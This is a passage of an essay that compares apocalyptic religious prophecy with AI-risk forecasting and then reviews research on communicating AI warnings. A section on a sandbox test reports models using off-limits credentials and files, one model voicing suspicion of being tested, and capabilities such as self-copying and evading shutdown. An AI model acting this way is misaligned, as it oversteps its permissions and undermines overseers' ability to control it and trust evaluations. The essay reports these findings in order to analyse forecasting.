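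Koçak and colleagues also found that 76 percent of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. They had AI models supply the missing premises, and human coders checked a sample covering thirty speakers. Listeners have to fill in these premises themselves, and those who already share a speaker's assumptions may not notice that anything is missing. The study's sample also leans toward speakers who argue for their conclusions, since few podcast guests reason from private revelation.

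### What would change their minds

A forecaster who is asked what would count against a forecast can give a precise answer. For example, a hypothetical researcher, Omar, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 percent. He thinks there is a 25 percent chance that independent testers will report by 2030 that a model can copy itself, obtain money and evade shutdown. If they do, he would raise his estimate to 35 percent. If they don't, he would lower it to 15 percent.

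Omar's two answers, weighted by the probability of each result, should average to his current estimate, and they do (0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20). If he had said that bad news would raise his estimate to 35 percent and good news would leave it at 20, the average would be 23.75, so he should already believe 23.75. People make the same mistake when they count every possible result as support for a belief. For example, a preacher who treats rapid progress in AI as a sign of the end and a slowdown as God's patience would not lower his confidence after either result.

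In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The report describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project had 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave 0.12 percent.

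The participants spent weeks reading and arguing, then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One leading candidate was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Neither side moved much toward the other during the project. Even one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

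Participants on both sides named results that would matter to them, and the Forecasting Research Institute released the data as *adversarial-collab*, so outsiders can see how each person expected to react to each crux. The skeptics changed their views as little as the worried experts did, which makes it hard to blame the stalemate on apocalyptic thinking. The participants may have been stubborn, but perhaps nothing likely to happen by 2030 would tell us much about 2100. The two groups disagreed less about a longer period. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, counting collapses in population or well-being as well as extinction.

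Academics who try adversarial collaboration on other subjects also change their minds less often than one might hope. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported that nobody's had, and about 41 percent said it was "complicated". The 34 percent figure may be too high, since people often remember themselves as more open-minded than they were.

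*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) brought the study into a peer-reviewed journal on risk. Koçak and colleagues, who say the original took months of work and produced little convergence, used past interviews instead of participants. Their method can map a dispute between people who have never met, but it can't show whether anyone would change position when challenged.

The institute had also run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, and a follow-up in September 2025 checked the forecasts on its short-term questions. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to benchmark results that occurred. The skeptical superforecasters could still be right that fast progress won't kill anyone, but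 an evidence-responsive skeptic should have reconsidered the part of the argument that relied on slow progress.

### Forecasters who moved their dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median estimate for human-level AI was already 2028, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Early in 2026 the team judged that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That spring, after faster results on programming tests, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates for automated programming more than a year earlier.

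The direction of changes to a predicted date matters as much as their size. Miller's followers only moved their date later, and only after it had passed. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs in both directions before the predicted dates arrived, and gave reasons others could dispute. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they should have made it already.

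The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is outside the AI-safety movement, recently revised his forecasts in response to evidence. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His new dates may be wrong, but a major reason he changed them was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, where anyone can examine the results.

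Since 1999 Kurzweil has said that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and since 2005 he has placed the singularity in 2045. These dates may have stayed the same because they are good forecasts or because no evidence would change them.

Kurzweil's smaller predictions help to distinguish apocalyptic belief from evidence-responsive forecasting. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86 percent as correct or nearly so. Volunteers organized by the researcher Stuart Armstrong later graded the predictions for 2019 from the same 1999 book and judged more than half of them false. The comparison is inexact because the predictions cover different decades. Kurzweil deserves credit for making predictions that others could check, though less for how he graded them. He has had reason to doubt his method, but recent progress makes his 2029 date for human-level AI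 look far more plausible than it did to most experts when he chose it.

Groups of experts also revise their forecasts. AI researchers who answered a large 2022 survey gave a middle estimate of about 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. When the survey was repeated a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the estimate was 2047. A shift that large suggests that the earlier answers had little basis. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins 2025) reports that, across different wordings, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of 2,778 AI authors gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

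ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's review of extinction risks contains some of the best evidence that researchers in this field give up fears when the evidence changes. Scientists once thought that the Toba volcano nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago, but more recent evidence has made that unlikely. Astronomers have now tracked 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometer across, which puts the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. Their search could have found one on a collision course. Prophecy teachers seldom remove a sign from their lists because an investigation found nothing.

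### Insularity, dissent and near-certainty

AI-risk circles do worse on other tests. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals, out of 1,090 invited. Their answers formed two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool that people can always control and switch off, the other as an agent that might escape control. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, so the clusters aren't completely separate.

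The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field gives conflicting figures for this term. The summary says that 21 percent of respondents had heard of it, but the detailed results imply that about 37 percent knew at least a little about it.

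Field concludes that researchers should first learn the basic concepts, and some would probably become more concerned if they did. But a preacher could make the same argument about the Book of Daniel. People who know the terms of dispensationalism are also more likely to believe in the rapture, and people who find an idea silly seldom study it. The survey therefore can't show that knowledge causes concern.

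The safety researchers in the sample were a very small and unusually united group. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with "we can always just turn off our AIs" was 1.29, against 2.93 among academics. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field was working, and they were somewhat less familiar than their colleagues with practical machine learning. Agreement within a small group with shared training is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who trained separately.

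*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes a related criticism of existential risk research as a whole. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and measures a catastrophe by the enormous future value it would destroy. Most of humanity doesn't share the approach's assumptions, although the field often speaks on everyone's behalf. When they first released the paper in 2021, they wrote that senior colleagues had urged them not to publish because it might cost the field its funding. That is a serious mark against those colleagues. But the paper did come out, and it is now a chapter in a collection of research on global risk.

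Yudkowsky, who banned discussion of Roko's idea on LessWrong, is the obvious example of a charismatic figure. With Nate Soares, he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a title that leaves little room for uncertainty. In the late 1990s he wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, and he expected nanotechnology to become a mortal danger by about 2010. He later reversed his position on building superintelligence, a bigger change of mind than most public figures make.

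Yudkowsky's followers are free to say that he has been wrong. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's early failed predictions on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many of Yudkowsky's admirers read, and argued that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much. In an authoritarian sect Garfinkel would have risked expulsion. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, can remove members who persist in teaching against official doctrine.

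Near-certainty is a weakness in predictions of both doom and safety because it makes them hard to revise. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent would need overwhelming evidence to come down to even odds, and no evidence could move someone who puts it at zero. Yampolskiy's claim about permanent control has the further problem that no record of safe operation, however long, could refute it, because it covers all future time. It could be refuted only by finding a flaw in the argument.

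Andreessen also has difficulty with dissent. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) has a section called "The Enemy", which lists ideas he thinks stand in the way of progress, including "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but the section is still a clear example of what O'Leary meant by the topic of evil. Few AI-safety papers contain anything like it.

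### The three subjects compared

| Question | Prophecy ministries | AI-risk researchers and campaigners | AI optimists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can people avert or change the outcome? | Pensiero: no. Evans: they can slow it | Most: yes. Yampolskiy: only by not building superintelligence | Kurzweil: no, and he welcomes it. Andreessen: regulators could delay it |
| Is there a saved group? | Yes, true believers | None if AI kills everyone. Those who also hope for utopia give researchers a savior's role | Potentially everyone, though Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines |
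| Can outsiders check the argument? | Miller's arithmetic: yes, if they accept his reading of scripture. Biggs's visions: no | Mostly yes, though speakers leave out many premises | Kurzweil's trends: yes. Andreessen's promises: hardly |
| Did they name disconfirming results? | Miller: yes, a date. Calvary Hanford: no | Kokotajlo and the concerned group in Rosenberg's study: yes. Yampolskiy: hardly any | Kurzweil: yes. Andreessen's end to disease: no date |
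| Do beliefs move? | Hyatt: yes, on Y2K. Cowan's dispensationalists: not in essentials | Kokotajlo: yes, both ways. Rosenberg's participants: very little | Kurzweil: not on his main dates |
| Do they tolerate dissent? | Evangelicals often argue in public. Jehovah's Witnesses can expel dissenters | Forums publish sharp criticism, but Cremer and Kemp met pressure not to publish | Little evidence. Andreessen lists rival ideas as "the enemy" |

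The columns differ most in how people respond to the results of their predictions. Several AI-risk forecasters have stated their expectations in advance and then changed their estimates. Few prophecy teachers have done this, and those who did, like Miller, usually lost their following. The row on dissent is the least reliable, because people who leave a group quietly don't publish their reasons. All of the grades depend on which examples are chosen. Using Yudkowsky's title and Cannon's essay to represent their columns would make prophecy look more open to evidence than AI safety.

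### A safety claim that could have failed

Rosenberg's participants were arguing about 2100, but some claims about AI risk can be tested now. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports on a test in which Anthropic researchers put models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and deliberately weakened it so that a model could reach things outside. They counted how often each model used credentials or files it was supposed to leave alone. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

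Someone could have predicted beforehand that if Anthropic's training worked, the newer model would break out less often than Mythos 5. The newer model could instead have matched Mythos 5's rate of 39 percent or exceeded it. That rate shows that bad results do occur and that Anthropic reported one about its own product. No test could count against Endtime Ministries' claim about future world leaders.

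Mythos 5.2 broke out of sandboxes at nearly the same rate as Opus 5.5, 3.1 percent against 3.3 percent, so it did not do meaningfully better. It also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. A model that behaved well because it suspected a test would produce the same 3.1 percent as a trustworthy one. Anthropic also ran the test on its own model. Outside testers, and scenarios the model can't recognize as tests, would make the claim stronger. Even then, a low rate of breaking out of sandboxes would be only modest evidence about extinction.

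### Why careful people can still be wrong

The concerned experts and the skeptics in Rosenberg's study both gave numbers, argued with opponents and said what would change their estimates. The concerned experts estimated 20 percent and the skeptics 0.12 percent, so at least one group was far off despite these good practices.

Miller scores better than Lindsey on the questions about evidence, even though he was completely wrong. According to Reilly, Miller set out his calculations openly, invited criticism and answered his critics in print, while Lindsey never answered his. Miller's openness made it possible for everyone to find out that he was wrong. Lindsey reasoned that the generation alive when Israel was founded in 1948 would see the end, took a generation to be about 40 years, and suggested that 1988 would be a reasonable date for the rapture. He was tentative enough that nothing plainly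 refuted him. Miller's movement collapsed in little more than a decade, while Lindsey's outlook was still alive 30 years after his first bestseller.

The six questions therefore measure how quickly people would discover a mistake. The outcome of an extinction forecast would come too late for anyone to learn from it, so forecasters have to make the earlier steps in their arguments testable. Bareis and colleagues doubt that this is possible. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and concluded that the futures in them can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Many of the papers deserved the criticism, such as those that tied the danger to machines becoming conscious. But Bareis and colleagues searched only indexed journals, so they left out forecasts like *AI 2027*, even though they say that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate.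 Testers can check some of the earlier steps, such as whether a model evades shutdown.

Good habits also can't supply information that nobody has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains this with a die. Suppose one side certainly has a star, three others might, and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6, and rolling once more wouldn't tell you what is on the sides you haven't seen. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, and that a single probability hides it. An honest forecaster could instead give two figures, one for the risk the evidence already establishes and a higher one for the risk it can't rule out.

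## How to warn about AI without feeding end-times readings

Someone who gives an honest estimate of AI risk can't control how a congregation interprets it. The interpretation depends on what the warning claims, who passes it on, how frightening it sounds, whether listeners think anything would help, and what they could do themselves. Researchers have run good experiments on most of these factors, but mainly with general audiences and messages about health or climate change, so applying the results to people who expect the end of the world takes some guesswork.

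### The claim

Many people already think human extinction is a real possibility. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely it was this century, from any cause. The median answer was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority of governments and society. The medians were 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, so a 10 percent chance would not be enough for a typical participant.

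Those thresholds may not be very stable. When asked about extinction risk on its own, 63 percent of the same Americans agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority. When a separate group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but did not change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities were no different from those of untrained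 people, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent without the training.

Neither experiment raised anyone's estimate of the risk, so they can't show what a frightening forecast would do. But they suggest that numbers alone have little effect on what people want done. The reason to give a probability is accuracy, and rounding it up would probably achieve little.

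A year without a probability is one of the worst things to put in a warning about AI. A 10 percent chance may not even alarm someone like Pensiero, who thinks the end is certain. A date is more useful to him because he can add it to the other signs. If nothing happens by then, he will still believe his prophecy, and the scientists may get the blame.

Climate scientists can point to near-unanimous agreement. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Telling them that scientists agree humans are changing the climate reduced misperceptions by 0.47 of a standard deviation and slightly increased belief in climate change, but did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

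Rosenberg's study showed that AI researchers have no such agreement about extinction. They come closer to agreeing on a weaker claim, since most of the AI professionals in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A warning built on that claim would be easier to defend, and the climate result suggests that leaving out the word "crisis" would weaken it little.

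Some critics would leave extinction out of warnings about AI because they think it distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

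The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, where people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

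Hoes and Gilardi did not report results by religion, and reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage. Still, their results make the fear of distracting people from present harms a weak reason to keep quiet about extinction. Talking only about present harms would not keep a warning out of prophecy teaching, because surveillance and control over payments fit Revelation 13 better than extinction does.

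### What NASA did about 2012

Before December 21, 2012, the date of the Mayan calendar scare, NASA had to respond directly to people who feared the world would end. David Morrison, an astronomer who took the public's questions for the agency, received thousands about it. He said some came from young people who were considering suicide.

NASA answered the rumors one at a time online. The Mayan calendar would start a new cycle, as a kitchen calendar does on January 1. The Earth and Sun line up roughly with the center of the galaxy every December. Believers feared Nibiru, a hidden planet supposedly about to hit the Earth. NASA replied that an object so close would already be visible to the naked eye, and that the same planet had been predicted to arrive in May 2003. About ten days before the predicted date, it also released a video explaining why the world had not ended.

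The reply about Nibiru was the best of these because anyone could go outside and check it. Barkun's improvisers treat an official denial as evidence of a cover-up, but an empty patch of sky is harder to dismiss. It is unclear how many people NASA persuaded, since the matter would have been settled anyway when December 22 arrived.

AI researchers can use NASA's method to answer particular false stories, but they can't copy its conclusion, because they don't know that AI will be safe. For example, anyone can look up Anthropic's published account of the blackmail test and see that the engineer in Pensiero's story was fictional. Someone who believes that a being has awakened in a chatbot can open a new conversation, paste in a prompt for a bored and skeptical character, and see how the chatbot responds. This check won't persuade everyone, but people can do it themselves without trusting an AI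 company.

### Who delivers the warning

An AI insider's warning carries weight in a sermon even if the insider doesn't want it to. Insiders can at least avoid using religious language themselves, such as Hinton's "godlike".

Some people who worry about AI have been tempted to encourage end-times readings. On an online forum for effective altruists, a man raised Christian who had become agnostic proposed persuading Christians to support regulation by presenting unaligned AI as the Antichrist. He had made a chatbot that claimed to be Jesus, and hoped the Vatican would warn priests about it and readers would alert their pastors.

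A Catholic reader who had grown up evangelical replied that such an introduction would have made them less likely to take AI risk seriously. The reader pointed out that anybody can claim to be Jesus, and that many evangelicals have learned to distrust people who match Revelation to the news and then ask for something. The reader also thought it dishonest to steer religious beliefs one doesn't share toward a convenient conclusion. Another Christian doubted that the plan would work even on prophecy enthusiasts, because they expect a battle with a personal Satan, and an AI that killed everyone would be more like a meteor.

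These are only a few readers' opinions, and the last one is partly mistaken, since Evans and Schmidt found a place for AI in prophecy without much trouble. But they left the prophesied end unchanged and made the danger a tyrant instead of extinction. So the proposer might have won listeners who feared a tyrant more than extinction and doubted that regulation could stop him. Some might have preferred Thiel's reading, in which people who call for regulation prepare the way for the Antichrist.

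One reader defended religious outreach in general, arguing that the world has roughly 800 million to a billion evangelicals and the AI industry mostly ignores them. That is a good reason to talk to evangelicals, but the outreach doesn't need to mention the Antichrist.

Churches already have teachings that support caution about AI and don't depend on when the world will end. On May 25, 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that it makes the ethics of AI "a religious imperative", as Pope Francis did with climate change. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (USCCB, 2026), published by the American bishops' conference, reports the central argument from the launch, that people are always more than their achievements, data profiles or any simulation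 of them because God calls them to a fuller life.

CARE's toolkit for preachers makes a similar case in evangelical terms. It starts from Genesis 1, where God tells people to fill the earth and subdue it, and treats technology as part of that work. Noah's ark is its example of technology used well, and the Tower of Babel its example of people using technology to glorify themselves. The toolkit says that because God made people in his image, their worth does not depend on being more intelligent than machines. It also says Christians should "advocate for limits and safeguards", and CARE has held events in Parliament and submitted parliamentary questions about AI.

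Arguments from dignity and stewardship don't depend on a predicted date, and listeners can accept them whatever they think about the rapture. They also come from people the congregation already trusts, though that trust has limits. After Pope Francis's climate encyclical in 2015, surveys found that politically conservative Catholics who had heard of it tended to trust him less on the subject.

CARE also tells congregations that AI will not end humanity and calls doomsday scenarios "very unlikely", which is the larger problem for people whose main concern is extinction. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can't honestly repeat those claims. The researcher and the charity can still campaign together for testing and safeguards while disagreeing openly about the worst case, which seems better than either of them pretending to agree.

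### Frightening wording

*Apocalypse Soon* (2011), by Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer, is the study people cite most often against dire warnings. Feinberg and Willer argued that many people need to believe the world is just, and that they protect this belief by doubting terrible forecasts that threaten it. Willer said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* that dire consequences threaten people's tendency "to see the world as safe, stable and fair".

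In one experiment by Feinberg and Willer, 97 students read an article on global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions. Those who believed strongly in a just world became more skeptical after the apocalyptic ending. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes their other experiment, which had 45 participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the rest unscrambled sentences with the opposite meaning to weaken it. Everyone then saw the same alarming message, and the first group was more skeptical about climate change afterwards.

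With 45 people, there were only about 22 in each group, so chance could easily have produced or exaggerated the difference. Feinberg and Willer later called the original studies underpowered in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which proposed replications with 6,860 people in total.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) began with five replication studies of three highly cited strategies. These studies had 3,216 participants and found limited evidence that the strategies persuade anyone. The team then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes, and the effects differed little between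 political parties. On this evidence, wording matters less than the communication literature has often implied.

Even if the 2011 result is real, it may not apply to people who expect the end times. A premillennialist doesn't think the present world is just or stable, and expects God to put it right later. A dire forecast confirms this view, so Pensiero's congregation has no need to deny the forecast. They are more likely to accept it and see no point in the remedy.

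Alarming language can also make people suspicious. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults ordinary climate headlines and "doom" headlines, and asked them to rate how manipulative each one was from 1 to 7. People who had received no preparation rated the ordinary headlines 3.31 on average and the doom headlines 4.40. For each extra point of manipulativeness people saw in the doom headlines, their intention to act for the environment was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that doom messages may undermine action, but people who already meant to do little might be quicker to see manipulation.

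The other half of the participants first watched a short video warning them about emotional manipulation in headlines, such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse", a technique psychologists call inoculation. The video raised the average manipulation rating of the doom headlines to 5.34 and left the rating of ordinary headlines almost unchanged, at 3.33. Viewers also shared fewer doom headlines and reported about the same intention to act as participants who hadn't watched the video.

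A church or an AI safety group could try the same thing by telling people in advance that others will turn a forecast into a sign by keeping its date, dropping its conditions and adding a verse of scripture. This is only an extrapolation, and it is harder to apply to AI because "climate apocalypse" exaggerates what most climate scientists expect, whereas some AI researchers mean "extinction" literally. A video that taught people to distrust the word "extinction" would also teach them to distrust an accurate report of those researchers' views.

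People do pass on doom messages. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a test of climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages full of doom made people more willing to share information about climate change, but lowered support for climate policy among skeptics. A careful warning about AI will therefore probably spread less than a careless one, but the careless one may make some of the people it reaches harder to persuade.

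### Whether anything would help

Frightening people works to some extent. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to make people act against it. The articles covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

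Many theories predict that a frightening message needs a statement about efficacy, which can tell people that the recommended action works (response efficacy) or that they are able to take it (self-efficacy). *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains the reasoning. People who feel threatened but able to respond try to control the danger, while those who feel threatened and helpless try to control their fear by avoiding the message, playing it down or rejecting it.

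Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work without efficacy messages, but less well than with them. They found no support for the stronger claim that fear without efficacy backfires, and no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Fear appeals also worked better when they stressed that the danger was severe and that the listener was personally at risk, and when they recommended doing something once instead of repeatedly. A later meta-analysis found that adding information about self-efficacy made no difference, so the evidence for reassuring people about their own abilities is mixed.

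There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the average. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that the studies often compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. Dolores Albarracín, the senior researcher, advised against relying on fear alone and thought teaching people the skills they need would usually work better. Behavior is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured what people did, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus did not change how many got vaccinated.

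Climate research on efficacy is mixed. In *Problem-oriented or solution-oriented*, people who read stories about solutions had stronger intentions to act than people who read stories about problems. But *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of “The 2024 State of the Climate”* found that putting more emphasis on efficacy in a prominent scientific warning changed little, apart from modest improvements among Democrats who read it in the style of a news article. It seems reasonable to include something people can do, without expecting a large effect.

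AI also differs from tetanus in that people can't protect themselves individually, as they can with a vaccine. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' research seem to understand this. Of the first group of Americans, 92 percent thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction. When other participants rated who could make a meaningful difference, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.78, companies 4.87 and typical citizens 3.04. An honest efficacy statement about AI therefore covers what governments or companies could do and how a citizen could push them to do it. Asking for a single act, such as writing to a representative before a particular vote, fits the evidence that people respond better to one-time requests.

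People who expect God to bring the end are harder to reach this way, since Billet and colleagues found them less supportive of extreme action. Asking them for things that make sense even if the end is fixed would probably help. For example, people could join Feldhahn's food-sharing project for Y2K without settling when Christ would return. Asking them to support testing AI models before release is similar, because a dangerous product can hurt people before the end comes.

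A national law requiring AI testing may avoid the suspicion that a global regulator arouses in people who fear a world government. If an international agreement is the best policy, its supporters should say so, even to people they expect to object.

### One warning, rewritten

Suppose that somebody begins with the sentence "AI will wipe out humanity within ten years." The table adds one element at a time.

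| What changes | New wording | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | "One researcher at a leading AI company puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Some skeptical forecasters put it near 0.1 percent for the whole century." | Reasoning: survival past the date would no longer look like a refutation |
| Condition | "The main fear is that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them." | Reasoning: the end becomes something people can avert |
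| What would change the estimate | "The danger would look greater if outside testers found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. It would look smaller if much stronger models kept failing to do so." | Reasoning: listeners can follow the evidence before the date |
| What people can do | "Governments could require outside tests before release, and you can ask your representative to support that." | Experiments, mostly on health, with weaker support from climate messages |

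The probability comes from the forecast that reached church newspapers in September 2026, and the skeptical figure comes from Rosenberg's study. The original sentence presented a chance of a little over 10 percent as a certainty. Restoring the number makes the warning accurate, but the research by Coleman and colleagues gives no reason to think that this will change anyone's priorities.

The added condition is the part that a preacher who believes in a fixed end is most likely to remove. The rewritten warning makes this easy because it is now a paragraph, and a headline writer or a pastor will quote one sentence, probably the one with the 10 percent in it. The condition is safer inside the main sentence, preferably at the start: "If companies build AI that nobody can control, it could kill everyone, and outside testing would help us find that out in time." Some speakers will still remove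 the "if", but they will have to deliberately cut the sentence in half to do it.

The third row requires the most effort from listeners and may bore some of them. It is still useful to people who have heard predictions fail, because it lists results that could come in long before anyone knows the final outcome. Only the last row is based mainly on experiments, and those experiments were about actions such as vaccination, which protect the person who takes them.

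The whole paragraph would not be difficult to test. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand churchgoers to read the original or the rewritten version, measure their end-time beliefs with Billet's questionnaire, and ask them a week later to repeat the warning in their own words. The important result would be how many people still remembered the condition.

### Does careful wording mislead?

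Some people who think AI may kill everyone will object that this care makes a true warning sound less urgent than it is. *Big bang, low bar* gives the principle behind the objection: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The essay criticizes the journal *Nature* for telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday. On this view, a listener who hears "10 percent", "some skeptics" and "if" will be reassured, even though a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is an emergency.

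The objection is right about tone. The evidence doesn't show that a speaker has to sound calm, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that warnings work better when they stress how severe the danger is. A speaker can express alarm without changing the probability, for example by saying that a 10 percent chance of extinction is appalling and that no company should be allowed to impose it.

The objection is weaker as a defense of the original sentence. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent but says "will" is telling listeners something false, even with good motives. Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99.99 percent, can say "will" and mean it, but he should add that most experts disagree with him, since listeners can't tell that from the sentence.

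Careful wording can mislead in other ways. A speaker who says outside testing will keep people safe, because messages with a remedy persuade better, exaggerates the remedy as much as the original sentence exaggerated the doom. Testing might miss the danger, particularly if models behave well when they detect signs of a test. Leaving out extinction for fear of what preachers will do with it would also mislead people, and it probably wouldn't work. Congregations like Hutchinson's are already asking about AI, and they will hear about the worst case from someone else if researchers won't discuss it with them.
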